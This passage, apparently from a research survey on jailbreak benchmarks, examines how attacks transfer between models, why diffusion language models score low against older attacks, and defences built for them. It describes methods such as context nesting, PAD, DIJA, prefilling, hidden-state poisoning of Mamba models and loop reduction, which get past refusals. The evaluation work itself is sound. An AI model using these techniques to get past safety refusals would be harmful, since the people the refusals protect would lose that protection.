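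Phang and colleagues used four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The filtering method, AFLite, starts with a model, called the adversary, that has had some training on the task, and records the adversary's internal representation of each question. It then trains 64 simple classifiers on those representations, each on a random part of the training data. If at least three quarters of the classifiers get a test question right, AFLite drops the question as too easy. It repeats this process until a round removes few examples. Phang and colleagues ran AFLite with each of 18 adversaries, then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered test.

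Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MNLI test, and none scored above 45 percent after the strongest adversary had filtered it. But the ranking of the models changed from one adversary to the next. When the adversary and the model under test came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually dropped several places and never rose. The only models that didn't drop were the weakest ones, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

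Phang and colleagues also give a more innocent explanation for the unstable rankings. A stronger adversary leaves a larger share of questions that are hard for every model. On MNLI and SNLI, the scores converged to between 35 and 45 percent, close to the 33 percent or so that a model would get by guessing among three answers. When scores are this close together, a few lucky guesses can move a model several places in the ranking. The same caution applies to a jailbreak benchmark on which every model scores between 0 and 5 percent.

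Noise is a good explanation for the general shuffling, but a poor one for the penalty on the adversary's own base model. Noise should have moved some of the weaker models up.

The filter also left a higher share of questions with doubtful answers. Annotators agreed on the label 88.5 percent of the time on average for the full MNLI test, compared with 73.2 percent for the questions left after filtering with the strongest adversary. Selecting jailbreaks could have a similar effect. A team that keeps every attack its judge marked as a success on A also keeps the attacks that the judge wrongly marked as successes, and those mistakes may not recur on B.

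Phang and colleagues looked more briefly at two datasets that people had written to fool a model. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, a test like MNLI, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored at chance on those rounds, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. Selecting questions that a model gets wrong pushes its score below what guessing would give. AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension test, gave broadly similar results. Only two of the models in the comparison had served as adversaries for these datasets, so Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the results. They suggested filtering with several different adversaries, much as a jailbreak suite can use several source families.

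### What makes two models fall to the same attacks

For jailbreaks, the size of the bias depends on φ, so it matters what makes φ high or low. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, which they published in 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They tested 20 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests under 33 jailbreak strategies, 10,329 prompts in all, ten times per prompt. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. An attack's strength was its average score on the source model, and the attack counted as a success on the target model if its best score there reached about 0.5.

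To compare the models themselves, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt and model, they listed the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly about four fifths of the way through its layers. By this measure, two models are similar if their lists overlap.

The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Very similar models never showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so low similarity between a new model and a benchmark's source models doesn't prove that φ is low. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

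Angell and colleagues then made some models more similar by training a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added some of the student's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. With Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, attacks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, although the student was never trained on the teacher's answers to harmful requests. This fits Zou and colleagues' explanation of why attacks built on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5.

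The training may also have changed the student's style and habits of answering, so the experiment doesn't prove that internal representations were the cause. All 20 models were autoregressive, so these results don't give a value of φ for diffusion models.

Their data also show that models respond inconsistently to the same prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores of the ten answers ranged from 0 to 1, the full scale. A team that selects attacks after trying each one once will therefore keep many that succeeded partly by luck.

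### The same training data, different weaknesses

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring φ directly. The researchers started with 75 small models of 1 billion parameters, which others had pretrained on 25 collections of data, using three random seeds for each collection. They gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each of these answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared every pair of models on how often each prompt got past the refusal.

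| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Second model's rate on the first model's weakest prompts, relative to the first | Prompts that reliably break the first and also reliably break the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 | 75.0% |
| Training data, but not the run | 0.811 | 0.931 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 | 58.7% |

The correlations are between rates, not yes-or-no outcomes, and are corrected for sampling noise, so they can't be used directly as φ in the formula. The third column comes from a real selection experiment, in which Chang and colleagues picked the tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. They chose the prompts using half of the first model's answers and scored that model on the other half, so prompts that had worked by luck didn't inflate its score. The last column uses a stricter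 criterion, counting a prompt as reliably breaking a model only if it gets past the refusal at least nine times in ten.

A drop of 7 or 8 percent is small compared with the drop from 100 to 28 in the invented example. But all these models have the same architecture and size and received the same safety training, so they are about as alike as separately pretrained models can be. The attacks that succeed presumably differ more between models from different developers.

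Part of the agreement also comes from prompts that are easy or hard for every model. HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks combine 91 templates with 300 requests, so Chang and colleagues could estimate how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, and subtract both effects. On those prompts, the subtraction increased the gap between the correlation for models from the same run and the correlation for models from two runs on the same data from 0.210 to 0.525. The models differed mainly in which combinations of template and request broke them.

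Even the best attack often differed between models. The same one of the 91 templates was most successful on both models in 67 percent of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different runs on the same data. So even if the target belongs to the same family as a benchmark's source models, a tester can't assume that it has the same weaknesses.

The study's main weakness is its judge, which only checks whether a model refused and misses many refusals. The judge put the prompts' average success rate at 52.8 percent, but a manual check lowered it to 27.8 percent. The researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models themselves and found the same pattern, so the judge is unlikely to have caused the pattern.

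### Inside the models

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) examines why some attacks transfer between models and others don't. It distinguishes attacks on the input that models share, such as text, from attacks on a model's internal representations. The researchers built internal attacks that jailbroke one language model but failed on others. In models that take images as well as text, internal attacks could transfer if the models' representations were sufficiently aligned. The stored attacks in a benchmark are text, which every model takes as input, so φ could be well above zero even between unlike models.

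An attack that works on one model may fail on another, because models can react differently to the same text. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 10,000 optimised suffixes per model, similarity in meaning between prompts predicted transfer only weakly. Three quantities measured inside the model predicted transfer better, including how strongly the request triggers refusal and how far the suffix pushes the model away from refusal.

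There is some evidence that different jailbreaks work in a similar way within one model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction in a model's internal activity from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken quite different ones. If several models have such a common mechanism, their failures should be correlated across many kinds of attack.

### Attacks that work on nearly every model

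The bias shrinks when the candidate attacks are strong, because if most of them work on every model, it hardly matters which model the team used to choose them. When a share p of the pool works against each of two models, selection creates a gap of (1 − p)(1 − φ) between their scores. With p = 0.2 and φ = 0.1, as in the invented example, the gap is 72 points. With p = 0.9 and the same φ, it is 9 points.

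Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They generated attacks on four open models and picked 500 prompts for a benchmark. Prompts picked at random succeeded 53.1 percent of the time on average against models not used to build the benchmark. When they instead chose the prompts that broke the most models out of the four, the average rose to 81.8 percent. Selecting on some models therefore found attacks that were strong on others, as a positive φ predicts.

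They also tested for bias by rebuilding the benchmark without the Llama models, and then without the Gemma model. If selection had been unfair to relatives of the source models, the relatives' scores should have dropped. They dropped by at most 1.6 points, with Gemma 2 27B going from 90.2 to 88.6 percent. This is good evidence that a benchmark built from strong, readable attacks on several models need not be badly biased. It is weaker evidence about a new architecture, because all four source models were autoregressive, and removing one family left the others in place. With the stronger selection, the benchmark could also confidently separate only 71.1 percent of the pairs of models, down from 86.7 percent with random selection, because most attacks now worked on most models.

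Public competitions provide evidence from attacks that people wrote by hand, mostly against agents, which use tools on a user's behalf. The results may therefore not carry over to harmful questions in a chat. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with 22 models and 1.8 million attempted attacks. One reusable attack worked on 58 percent of the forbidden behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33 percent each for Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from other developers. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

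Attacks that broke the more robust models in that contest also transferred especially well. The formula accounts for this even if φ is the same for every pair of models. Suppose that 5 percent of the attacks in a pool break a robust model and 40 percent break a weak one, with φ = 0.2. About 83 percent of the attacks that break the robust model also break the weak one, but only about 10 percent of those that break the weak model also break the robust one. A benchmark built on a weak source model will therefore make robust models look very safe, and this impression will be partly correct.

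*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that tested 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several model families, but participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have inflated the apparent transfer. The organisers published only 95 attacks, which had broken Qwen, an open model, but had not transferred to any closed model. Withholding the rest is sensible, but anyone who used those 95 to compare Qwen with the same closed models would find Qwen very vulnerable and the closed models almost perfectly safe because of how the organisers chose the attacks.

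### φ between architectures

Some attacks transfer because they exploit tendencies that autoregressive models share. In *SoK*'s comparison, the attack that transferred best succeeded on other models about 43 percent of the time on average. *SoK* attributes this to the models' tendency to continue from an opening such as "sure". That tendency should raise φ among autoregressive models, but it may raise φ much less between them and a masked diffusion model, which can fill in the opening of its response late in generation.

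The evidence from diffusion models is mixed. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) reports that an attack built on Vicuna succeeded on 1.0 percent of JailbreakBench's requests when the researchers sent it unchanged to a version of MMaDA, and on 85.0 percent after they adapted it to the way MMaDA writes. But *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that a different attack transferred to two diffusion models, Dream and Fast-dLLM-v2, 85.9 and 88.8 percent of the time, about as often as to open autoregressive models (75 to 87 percent). Both diffusion models started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, so they may have inherited some of its weaknesses.

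## Diffusion language models: low scores, and what later attacks found

Most attacks developed for autoregressive models do poorly on diffusion models, while attacks developed for diffusion models often succeed on more than half of the requests. Researchers disagree about how much safety the poor results of the autoregressive attacks reflect, partly because they used different baselines and judged the answers differently.

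### The low scores

He and colleagues measured GCG's 16 percent success rate on LLaDA-1.5 while forcing the model to write from left to right. This restriction may not matter much, because *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 15 percent on the same benchmark with the same model generating in blocks. Both rates look low next to the borrowed 50 percent for Llama-3-8B, but they fall well inside JailbreakBench's range for autoregressive models, from 3 percent for Llama 2 7B to 80 percent for Vicuna.

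He and colleagues also tried attacks that only send text. PAIR succeeded on 18 percent of JailbreakBench's requests to LLaDA and 8 percent of those to Dream. The plain requests alone succeeded 15 and 0 percent of the time, so PAIR added very little. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, reached 12 and 5 percent. On HarmBench, every attack they tried succeeded less often on the diffusion models than on GPT-4o.

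The results in *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (July 2025) are even lower. Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of LLaDA and MMaDA on requests from AdvBench. The chat version of LLaDA gave harmful answers to 6 percent of the plain requests, 2 percent of those with a GCG suffix and none of those that PAIR had rewritten. They attribute these results to incompatibility.

Wen and colleagues found a much smaller difference between the two kinds of model. They compared four diffusion models with two autoregressive ones under two attacks, PAIR and AIM (a popular hand-written role-play prompt). Both kinds resisted these attacks about equally well on three benchmarks, and in some comparisons the diffusion models did better. They attributed this to ordinary safety training. A paper by He and colleagues cites this work as reporting that existing jailbreaks are substantially less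 effective on diffusion models, which overstates what it found.

### Why the studies disagree

A diffusion model can look easier or harder to jailbreak depending on which autoregressive model it is compared with, as the gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna shows. He et al. used GPT-4o for their text-only comparison. Zhang et al. used three autoregressive models to compare speed, but their table of success rates covers only diffusion models. Their claim that older attacks are weaker against diffusion models therefore relies on results reported elsewhere.

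The judge makes an even larger difference. ReNeLLM is an attack that rewrites a request and embeds it in other material. On JailbreakBench, its success rate against Dream was 11 percent in He and colleagues' study, with GPT-4o as judge, and 11.5 percent in Wen and colleagues' study, with Llama 3 70B. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* reports 74 percent for the same attack, model and benchmark, with Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, as judge. The three teams may have run the attack differently, but GPT-4o rated the answers in the third study only 2.5 out of 5 for harmfulness on average, so many of the answers counted as successes were probably not complete harmful answers.

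The studies also allowed different answer lengths. Wen and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and found that PAIR's success rate against LLaDA on HarmBench was 43.6 percent, while He and colleagues allowed 128 tokens and found a rate of 33 percent. Wen and colleagues also show one sensitive request that LLaDA-1.5 refused when limited to a short answer and answered harmfully when allowed a longer one. One example doesn't establish that length caused the difference in rates, but a low score from a test with a short limit may reflect the limit rather than the model's safety.

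Attacks designed for autoregressive models also vary widely in how well they work on diffusion models. ReNeLLM succeeded on 63 percent of JailbreakBench's requests to LLaDA in one study and 80 percent in another. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that supplies the first words of the answer, an idea closely tied to left-to-right generation, and it succeeded on 70 percent of requests to the chat version of LLaDA. Since LLaDA resists some older attacks completely but is easily broken by others, it would be wrong to call them all incompatible with diffusion models.

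Dream's scores were more consistently low, with nearly every older attack succeeding less than 10% of the time on HarmBench. But Dream was initialized from the weights of an autoregressive model, so diffusion may not be the reason.

### Attacks that do worse than asking

Some of the lowest scores are not evidence of safety, because the same model gives harmful answers more often when no attack is used. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* reports that MMaDA gave harmful answers to 57 percent of JailbreakBench's requests when asked directly. The rate was 32 percent with GCG, 26 percent with PAIR, and 1 percent with AutoDAN, an attack that automatically optimises readable prompts.

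Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on AdvBench. MMaDA's chat version complied with 48 percent of plain requests and 6 percent of those rewritten by PAIR, so the attack reduced compliance, much as GCG did with R2D2. The long, elaborate prompts may have been too hard for a fairly small model to follow, or may have resembled jailbreaks in its training data.

The baseline is uncertain. Wen and colleagues measured 33 percent for plain requests to MMaDA on JailbreakBench, while the later study, using a different judge, measured 57 percent. Both figures are so far above 1 percent that the conclusion still holds.

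### The argument for real robustness

He and colleagues argue that at least part of the resistance is real, because a diffusion model has many chances to correct a bad start. Let t count the steps still to go, so that x_T is the fully masked answer and x₀ the finished one. Let S be the set of safe texts. The distance to the safe region is

D(x_t, S) = 1 − P[x_t ∈ S],

which is the probability that the text at step t lies outside the safe set. They then assume that each step shrinks this distance by some factor:

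D(x_{t−1}, S) ≤ α_t · D(x_t, S), with 0 ≤ α_t < 1.

Suppose an attack disturbs the text when t* steps remain and leaves it at a distance of at most δ. Applying the assumption once for every remaining step gives

D(x₀, S) ≤ δ · α₁ · α₂ · … · α_{t*}.

If α is 0.9 at every step and the starting distance is 0.8, one step brings the distance down to at most 0.72. After 27 steps it is at most 0.8 × 0.9²⁷, or about 0.047, so the chance of an unsafe answer falls from 80 percent to under 5 percent. He and colleagues used 32 steps in their main experiments, which would be enough. But the result is very sensitive to α. With α = 0.99, the same reduction takes 276 steps, and 32 steps would leave a distance of as much as 0.58.

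If the assumption holds, an attack that acts early should fail more often than one that acts late, because the model has more steps left to undo it. Autoregressive models have no comparable process.

To support the assumption, He and colleagues attacked LLaDA-1.5 with GCG on 100 requests. At each generation step they drew several samples and measured the share that contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. This share, their estimate of the distance, fell as generation went on.

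### Problems with the argument

He and colleagues acknowledge that the stepwise reduction is an assumption. They motivate it by analogy with the thermodynamics of diffusion and don't derive it from how LLaDA works. The assumption is also slightly too weak to show that enough steps make the attack's influence negligible, because factors below 1 need not multiply to something near 0. If α_t is 1 − 1/(t+1)², for instance, the product never falls below one half, and a distance of 0.8 could remain above 0.4 however many steps the model takes. The conclusion would follow if every factor stayed below some fixed number less than 1.

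The measure counts refusal phrases, but a text without one may still be harmless. By the last step, the estimated distance is essentially a phrase-matching success rate. By that measure, PAIR succeeded on 63 percent of JailbreakBench's requests to LLaDA-1.5, but the judge rated only 16 percent of the answers harmful. For many requests, the model's answer was outside the "safe" set yet harmless, so a drift towards refusal can't explain the low rate of harmful answers. The estimated distance may also decline during generation partly because an early draft has too few words to leave much room for "I'm sorry".

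The bound applies to an attacker who disturbs the text only once. A jailbreak prompt, however, is part of c, and each step has the form P(zₖ₋₁ | c, zₖ), so the prompt influences every prediction. The factors α_t therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and an attacker can look for prompts that push them towards 1.

He and colleagues report that the factors multiply to nearly 1 for the attacks that work. But they estimate each factor by dividing the distance at one step by the distance at the previous step, so the product is just the final distance divided by the initial one. A product near 1 therefore means only that the distance did not fall.

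An attack can succeed even when the distance falls. He and colleagues report that the distance stayed high under ReNeLLM on LLaDA-1.5. In an appendix, they report that it fell steadily on the original LLaDA under all four attacks they examined, including ReNeLLM, which still succeeded on 63 percent of requests to that model.

In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) looked for signs of self-correction in LLaDA. They scored each word by how closely the model's internal representation of it aligned with a direction associated with harm, then tracked the words that were above a threshold when the model committed to them. When a jailbreak succeeded, 80 percent of those words were still above the threshold after 32 steps, and 72 percent after 96 steps. Even when the jailbreak failed, 64 percent were still above it after 32 steps,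 and 60 percent after 96.

These figures measure a different quantity, so they can't be used directly in the inequality. But a fall from 100 to 64 percent in 32 steps is an average factor of about 0.986 per step, a much slower decline than the 0.9 in the example, and the decline almost stops afterwards. That makes sense for a model that never replaces a word once it has kept it, since later steps can only surround a harmful word with a refusal.

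### The failure case

He and colleagues also found the limits of the effect. ReNeLLM did far better than the other text-only attacks, so they tested its parts separately. With only its rewriting step, its success rate on LLaDA fell from 63 to 9 percent. Nearly all of its success came from what they call context nesting, which places the request inside a larger, harmless-looking task that the model then tries to complete.

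On JailbreakBench, context nesting succeeded on 86 percent of requests to LLaDA, 87 percent to LLaDA-1.5 and 33 percent to Dream. On HarmBench, the rates were 78, 79 and 14 percent. The attack doesn't need repeated attempts or a model to write the prompts. Longer answers and different step settings made little difference on the two LLaDA models.

In one paper, GCG had a 16 percent success rate against LLaDA-1.5, while an attack that only sends text had an 87 percent success rate on the same benchmark. For someone deciding whether to release LLaDA-1.5 to customers, the 16 percent figure is therefore almost useless as an estimate of what a determined user could do.

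He and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on Google's Gemini Diffusion and got unsafe output on 5 of 10 requests. Ten requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the 95 percent confidence interval is about 19 to 81 percent), but the result shows that the weakness is not limited to small research models.

Context nesting came from an attack on autoregressive models, but He and colleagues don't report its success rates on any of them. Their results show that LLaDA is easy to jailbreak, but not whether an autoregressive model of the same size and training would resist the attack any better.

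### Attacks suited to masked generation

Three other attacks exploit the way masked diffusion models work by acting on the unfinished answer.

Zhang and colleagues built their attack, PAD, to show that incompatibility explained the low scores. It succeeded on 86 to 97 percent of the AdvBench requests across four models. Two were base models without chat training, for which a high rate is weak evidence about safety measures. On the chat versions, PAD succeeded on 86 percent of requests for LLaDA and 97 percent for MMaDA. These rates are for the best of four wordings, and the other three ranged from 18 to 74 percent on LLaDA. A tester who tries only one version can therefore get a misleadingly low score even with an attack suited to the architecture.

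PAD's results are also evidence against stepwise reduction. If each step moved the text closer to safety, more steps should have made the model harder to attack. But when Zhang and colleagues used a variant of PAD and raised the number of steps from 32 to 64, the success rate on LLaDA's chat version rose from 58.5 to 82 percent, and it was still 76 percent with 256 steps. The bound describes a single disturbance, whereas the attack's text stays in place throughout, which is closer to what a real attacker would do.

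Wen and colleagues built DIJA, an attack that manipulates only the model's answer and does not disguise the harmful request. When GPT-4o prepared the attack, DIJA succeeded on 81 to 88 percent of JailbreakBench requests to four diffusion models. They also tested three diffusion models for writing code, which gave harmful answers to 14.5 to 30.8 percent of HarmBench requests without an attack and 46.5 to 52.8 percent with DIJA.

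*Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (October 2026) gives the clearest before-and-after comparison, because the researchers kept the older attack and changed only how it reached the diffusion model. The table shows HarmBench rates from this study and from Wen and colleagues. Most of the figures for older attacks are identical in the two papers, so each matching pair should count as one measurement.

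| Model | Plain request | Best older attack sent directly | AutoDAN sent directly | DIJA | AutoDAN, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 17.7% | 43.6% (PAIR) | 11.5% | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| Dream | 0.0% | 6.7% (GCG) | 6.5% | 60.5% | 76.5% |
| MMaDA | 29.0% | 40.0% (PAIR) | 0.8% | 47.3% | 61.3% |

The jump from 0.8 to 61.3 percent on MMaDA is so large partly because it is measured against AutoDAN, an unusually weak baseline. Compared with the best older attack, the gain is 21 points on MMaDA and 32 on LLaDA. On Dream it is 70 points, so the older attacks greatly understate that model's vulnerability.

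The converted attack also measures something slightly different from an ordinary jailbreak. The researchers first used AutoDAN to get a harmful answer from Mistral 7B, an autoregressive model, and then gave the diffusion model part of that answer to complete. Since the attacker already has a harmful answer from Mistral, a high success rate shows that the target will often complete a partial harmful answer, but not that it would have supplied the content unaided.

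Using Mistral's answers also makes the results depend on the source model again. When the researchers converted a different attack, called RA, its success rate on LLaDA was 41.3 percent with answers from Mistral and 28.5 percent with answers from Vicuna, another autoregressive model.

The same study acknowledges that diffusion models have some real resistance to conventional jailbreak prompts, with Dream the most resistant, which is a reasonable reading of the table. Someone who pastes a known jailbreak prompt from the internet into Dream will usually not get a harmful answer.

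### Who controls the decoding

One objection to PAD, DIJA and the converted attack is that users of a hosted model can't access the unfinished answer. He et al. class PAD and DIJA as white-box attacks for this reason. If a company offers a diffusion model through an ordinary chat window, its users may be unable to carry out PAD, despite the attack's reported 97 percent success rate.

Wen and colleagues accept that DIJA depends on such control. Anyone who downloads an open model has it. For a closed model, the provider would have to offer a function for editing or filling in text, and could block the attack by not letting users choose where the blanks go. But filling in text is one of the attractions of a diffusion model, so they expect providers to offer it.

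In a test on LLaDA, limiting the attacker to a single blank reduced DIJA's success rate on HarmBench from 55.5 to 31.5 percent, still well above the 17.7 percent for plain requests.

Context nesting uses only text and needs no special access, so comparing it with DIJA shows how much the objection matters for a given model. He et al. tested both attacks. On LLaDA, context nesting succeeded on 86 percent of JailbreakBench's requests and DIJA on 81 percent, and the HarmBench rates were 78 and 55 percent. Taking away control of the decoding would therefore do little to protect LLaDA. On Dream, context nesting succeeded on 33 percent of JailbreakBench's requests and DIJA on 90 percent, and the HarmBench rates were 14 and 58 percent. A hosted version of Dream with no fill-in function would therefore be considerably safer than the headline rates suggest.

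A fair comparison between architectures also requires giving attackers similar access. Wen and colleagues liken DIJA to prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of an autoregressive model's answer. When they wrote, Anthropic's API allowed prefilling and OpenAI's did not. If an attacker may edit a diffusion model's draft, an attacker of an autoregressive model should be allowed to prefill. The studies report their decoding-level attacks only on diffusion models, so their success rates show that these models are vulnerable, but not that they are more vulnerable than autoregressive ones. The strongest attack on Llama 2 7B, an autoregressive model, also reached 90 percent on JailbreakBench.

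### Safety as a barrier

The various attacks look less like a list of unrelated tricks in Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, published in September. They picture safety training as shaping a landscape with a safe basin and a harmful one, separated by a barrier. The position in this landscape is the log-odds of a safe final answer:

ΔE = log [ P(safe answer) / P(harmful answer) ].

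A positive value puts the model in the safe basin and a negative one in the harmful basin. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so Bach and colleagues instead compare the total probability of 36 refusal words, such as "sorry", with that of 32 compliance words, such as "sure", at each masked position. In a made-up example, if the refusal words have a total probability of 0.30 and the compliance words 0.05, the ratio is 6 and its logarithm is positive.

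Before LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream had written anything, this ratio was already 5 to 11 times as high for plain harmful requests as for harmless ones. So the models tend to refuse from the start, which fits Wen and colleagues' view that the models' resistance to plain harmful requests comes from safety training.

An attack has to get the model across the barrier, and Bach and colleagues prove that crossing it has a minimum cost in "kinetic energy", a measure of how fast the model's predictions change. If ΔE goes from +δ to −δ over a stretch of generation of length τ, the cost is at least

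4δ² / (τ · M · G²),

where M is the largest number of masked positions during the stretch and G the greatest sensitivity of the log-odds to a change in the predictions. Doubling δ quadruples the minimum cost, and a faster crossing costs more.

They turned this into a detector that combines the initial ratio with two measures of how quickly the predictions move. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless request, so guessing would score 0.5. The initial ratio alone missed PAD and DIJA, scoring between 0.15 and 0.49 on them. With all three signals, the detector scored at least 0.83 on every attack they tested.

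One of their experiments tests stepwise reduction almost directly. The attack changes the draft partway through generation, which is the situation He and colleagues' bound describes. LLaDA partly recovered from an intervention at step 1 of 128, but not from one at step 8, although about 120 steps remained. With α = 0.9, those steps should have eliminated any disturbance. LLaDA seems to correct itself to some extent, but only early in generation.

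Bach and colleagues say that every known attack fits their scheme, but they did not test context nesting. It could be a hard case because if a prompt makes a harmful request look ordinary from the start, the initial ratio will be low, as it is for harmless requests, and the model will have no barrier to cross. Their tests varied only one setting at a time in known attacks, and they left attacks optimised against the detector to future work. Every configuration that escaped detection in those tests also failed to produce harmful content, which is encouraging, but a deliberate attacker would search much more thoroughly.

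### Defences built for diffusion models

Several groups have built special defences for diffusion language models, which suggests that diffusion alone does not make a model safe. Their results show how much the underlying models differ.

Wen and colleagues trained LLaDA on about 10,000 examples that paired DIJA's attacks with refusals. DIJA's success rate fell from 81 to 25 percent on JailbreakBench and from 55.5 to 32.5 percent on HarmBench. The model also lost some ability, with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, falling from 32.4 to 27.5 percent. The published rates cover only the attack used in training, so the model could still be vulnerable to other methods, as R2D2 was.

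Lee and colleagues intervene during generation without changing the model's weights. When the draft looks risky, their method nudges the model's internal representations towards refusal. After the first block, a small classifier checks the text and, if necessary, masks that block again so that the model has to rewrite it. In effect, this adds the self-correction that stepwise reduction assumes. They tested the method against DIJA, an attack that adds a fixed prefix, and PAP, which rephrases requests persuasively.

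| Defence | LLaDA, average of three attacks | LLaDA, DIJA only | Dream, average of three attacks | Dream, DIJA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 85.5% | 18.5% | 35.8% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 50.7% | 88.4% | 15.8% | 35.5% |
| DiffuGuard | 33.5% | 76.5% | 42.2% | 56.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | 22.7% | 63.4% | 17.3% | 36.0% |

On JailbreakBench, DiffuGuard, an earlier defence for diffusion models, helps LLaDA but more than doubles the average attack success rate on Dream. A simple reminder to behave responsibly helps Dream a little but makes LLaDA worse. A defence that works on one diffusion model can therefore harm another, so "diffusion model" is too broad a category for predicting safety.

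The averages also understate the risk from an attacker who picks the most effective attack. The new defence nearly halves LLaDA's average, mostly by reducing the prefix attack's success rate from 32.7 to 0.7 percent, but an attacker who chose DIJA would still succeed on 63.4 percent of requests. DIJA's success rate on undefended Dream is another reason to be careful when comparing studies, since it is 35.8 percent here and 88 to 90 percent in the two earlier ones.

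*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another defence that acts during generation. Its tests sensibly include both ordinary benchmark prompts and the two attacks made for masked diffusion, PAD and DIJA, because a defence tested only on ordinary prompts could score well due to the mismatch between attack and model.

### State-space, hybrid and looped models

State-space models such as Mamba, like diffusion models, differ from the models that the older benchmarks were built on. They still generate text from left to right, but where a transformer, the usual design, can directly access every earlier word, Mamba keeps a running summary of fixed size and cannot recover anything that drops out of it.

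Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found that certain short texts overwrite much of this summary. They placed such a text after scientific abstracts and asked models true-or-false questions about the abstracts. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's score fell by 62 percent on average, from an already low 0.24. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, stayed at or near 1. Jamba, a much larger hybrid of the two designs, withstood the simple versions of these texts, but its score collapsed under some optimised ones.

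The test measures memory and contains no harmful requests, but it is relevant to safety because a model may also forget an instruction. Le Mercier and colleagues found that the same kind of text made Jamba significantly more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. Pure transformers showed no such effect. Someone building a jailbreak benchmark on transformers has no reason to include this kind of attack, so a hybrid model could pass the benchmark and still have the weakness.

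Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, run the text through the same layers several times before producing each word, which lets them do extra reasoning that never appears as text. If the finding in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) holds generally, the number of loops is part of the test conditions, like the number of steps in a diffusion model. Users who can change the number of loops could also use it to bypass refusals.

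However, a response that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) gives examples from Ouro, a family of small looped models, responding to AdvBench requests. The models refused without interference. When the researchers disturbed the loops, one model repeated a single token and another answered a multiple-choice question that wasn't in the prompt. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would count both as successful jailbreaks.

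A buyer cannot judge how safe a state-space, hybrid or looped model is from these findings, because they are too few and too unlike an ordinary test of harmful requests. They do show settings and weaknesses that a benchmark built on standard transformers would miss.

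## Ruling out other reasons for a low score

A low attack success rate on LLaDA-1.5, or on any other unfamiliar model, can come from the judge, the number of attempts, the settings, the model's limited ability or the weights it started from. Testers can check all of these with existing attacks. They should check the judge first because every later check relies on its verdicts. They should also keep every answer, with its settings and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logs of earlier ones were not detailed enough.

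### Errors in the judging

Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Of all the answers, the judge correctly flags a share TPR·α and wrongly flags a share FPR·(1 − α). The expected score is the sum:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that have the same true rate of harmful answers, 0.5. The judge classifies 80 percent of each system's answers correctly, yet one system scores 0.60 on average and the other 0.46. This happens if the judge flags 90 percent of the first system's harmful answers and 30 percent of its harmless ones, but 76 percent and 16 percent of the second system's. A tester who knew only the judge's overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second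 system was safer.

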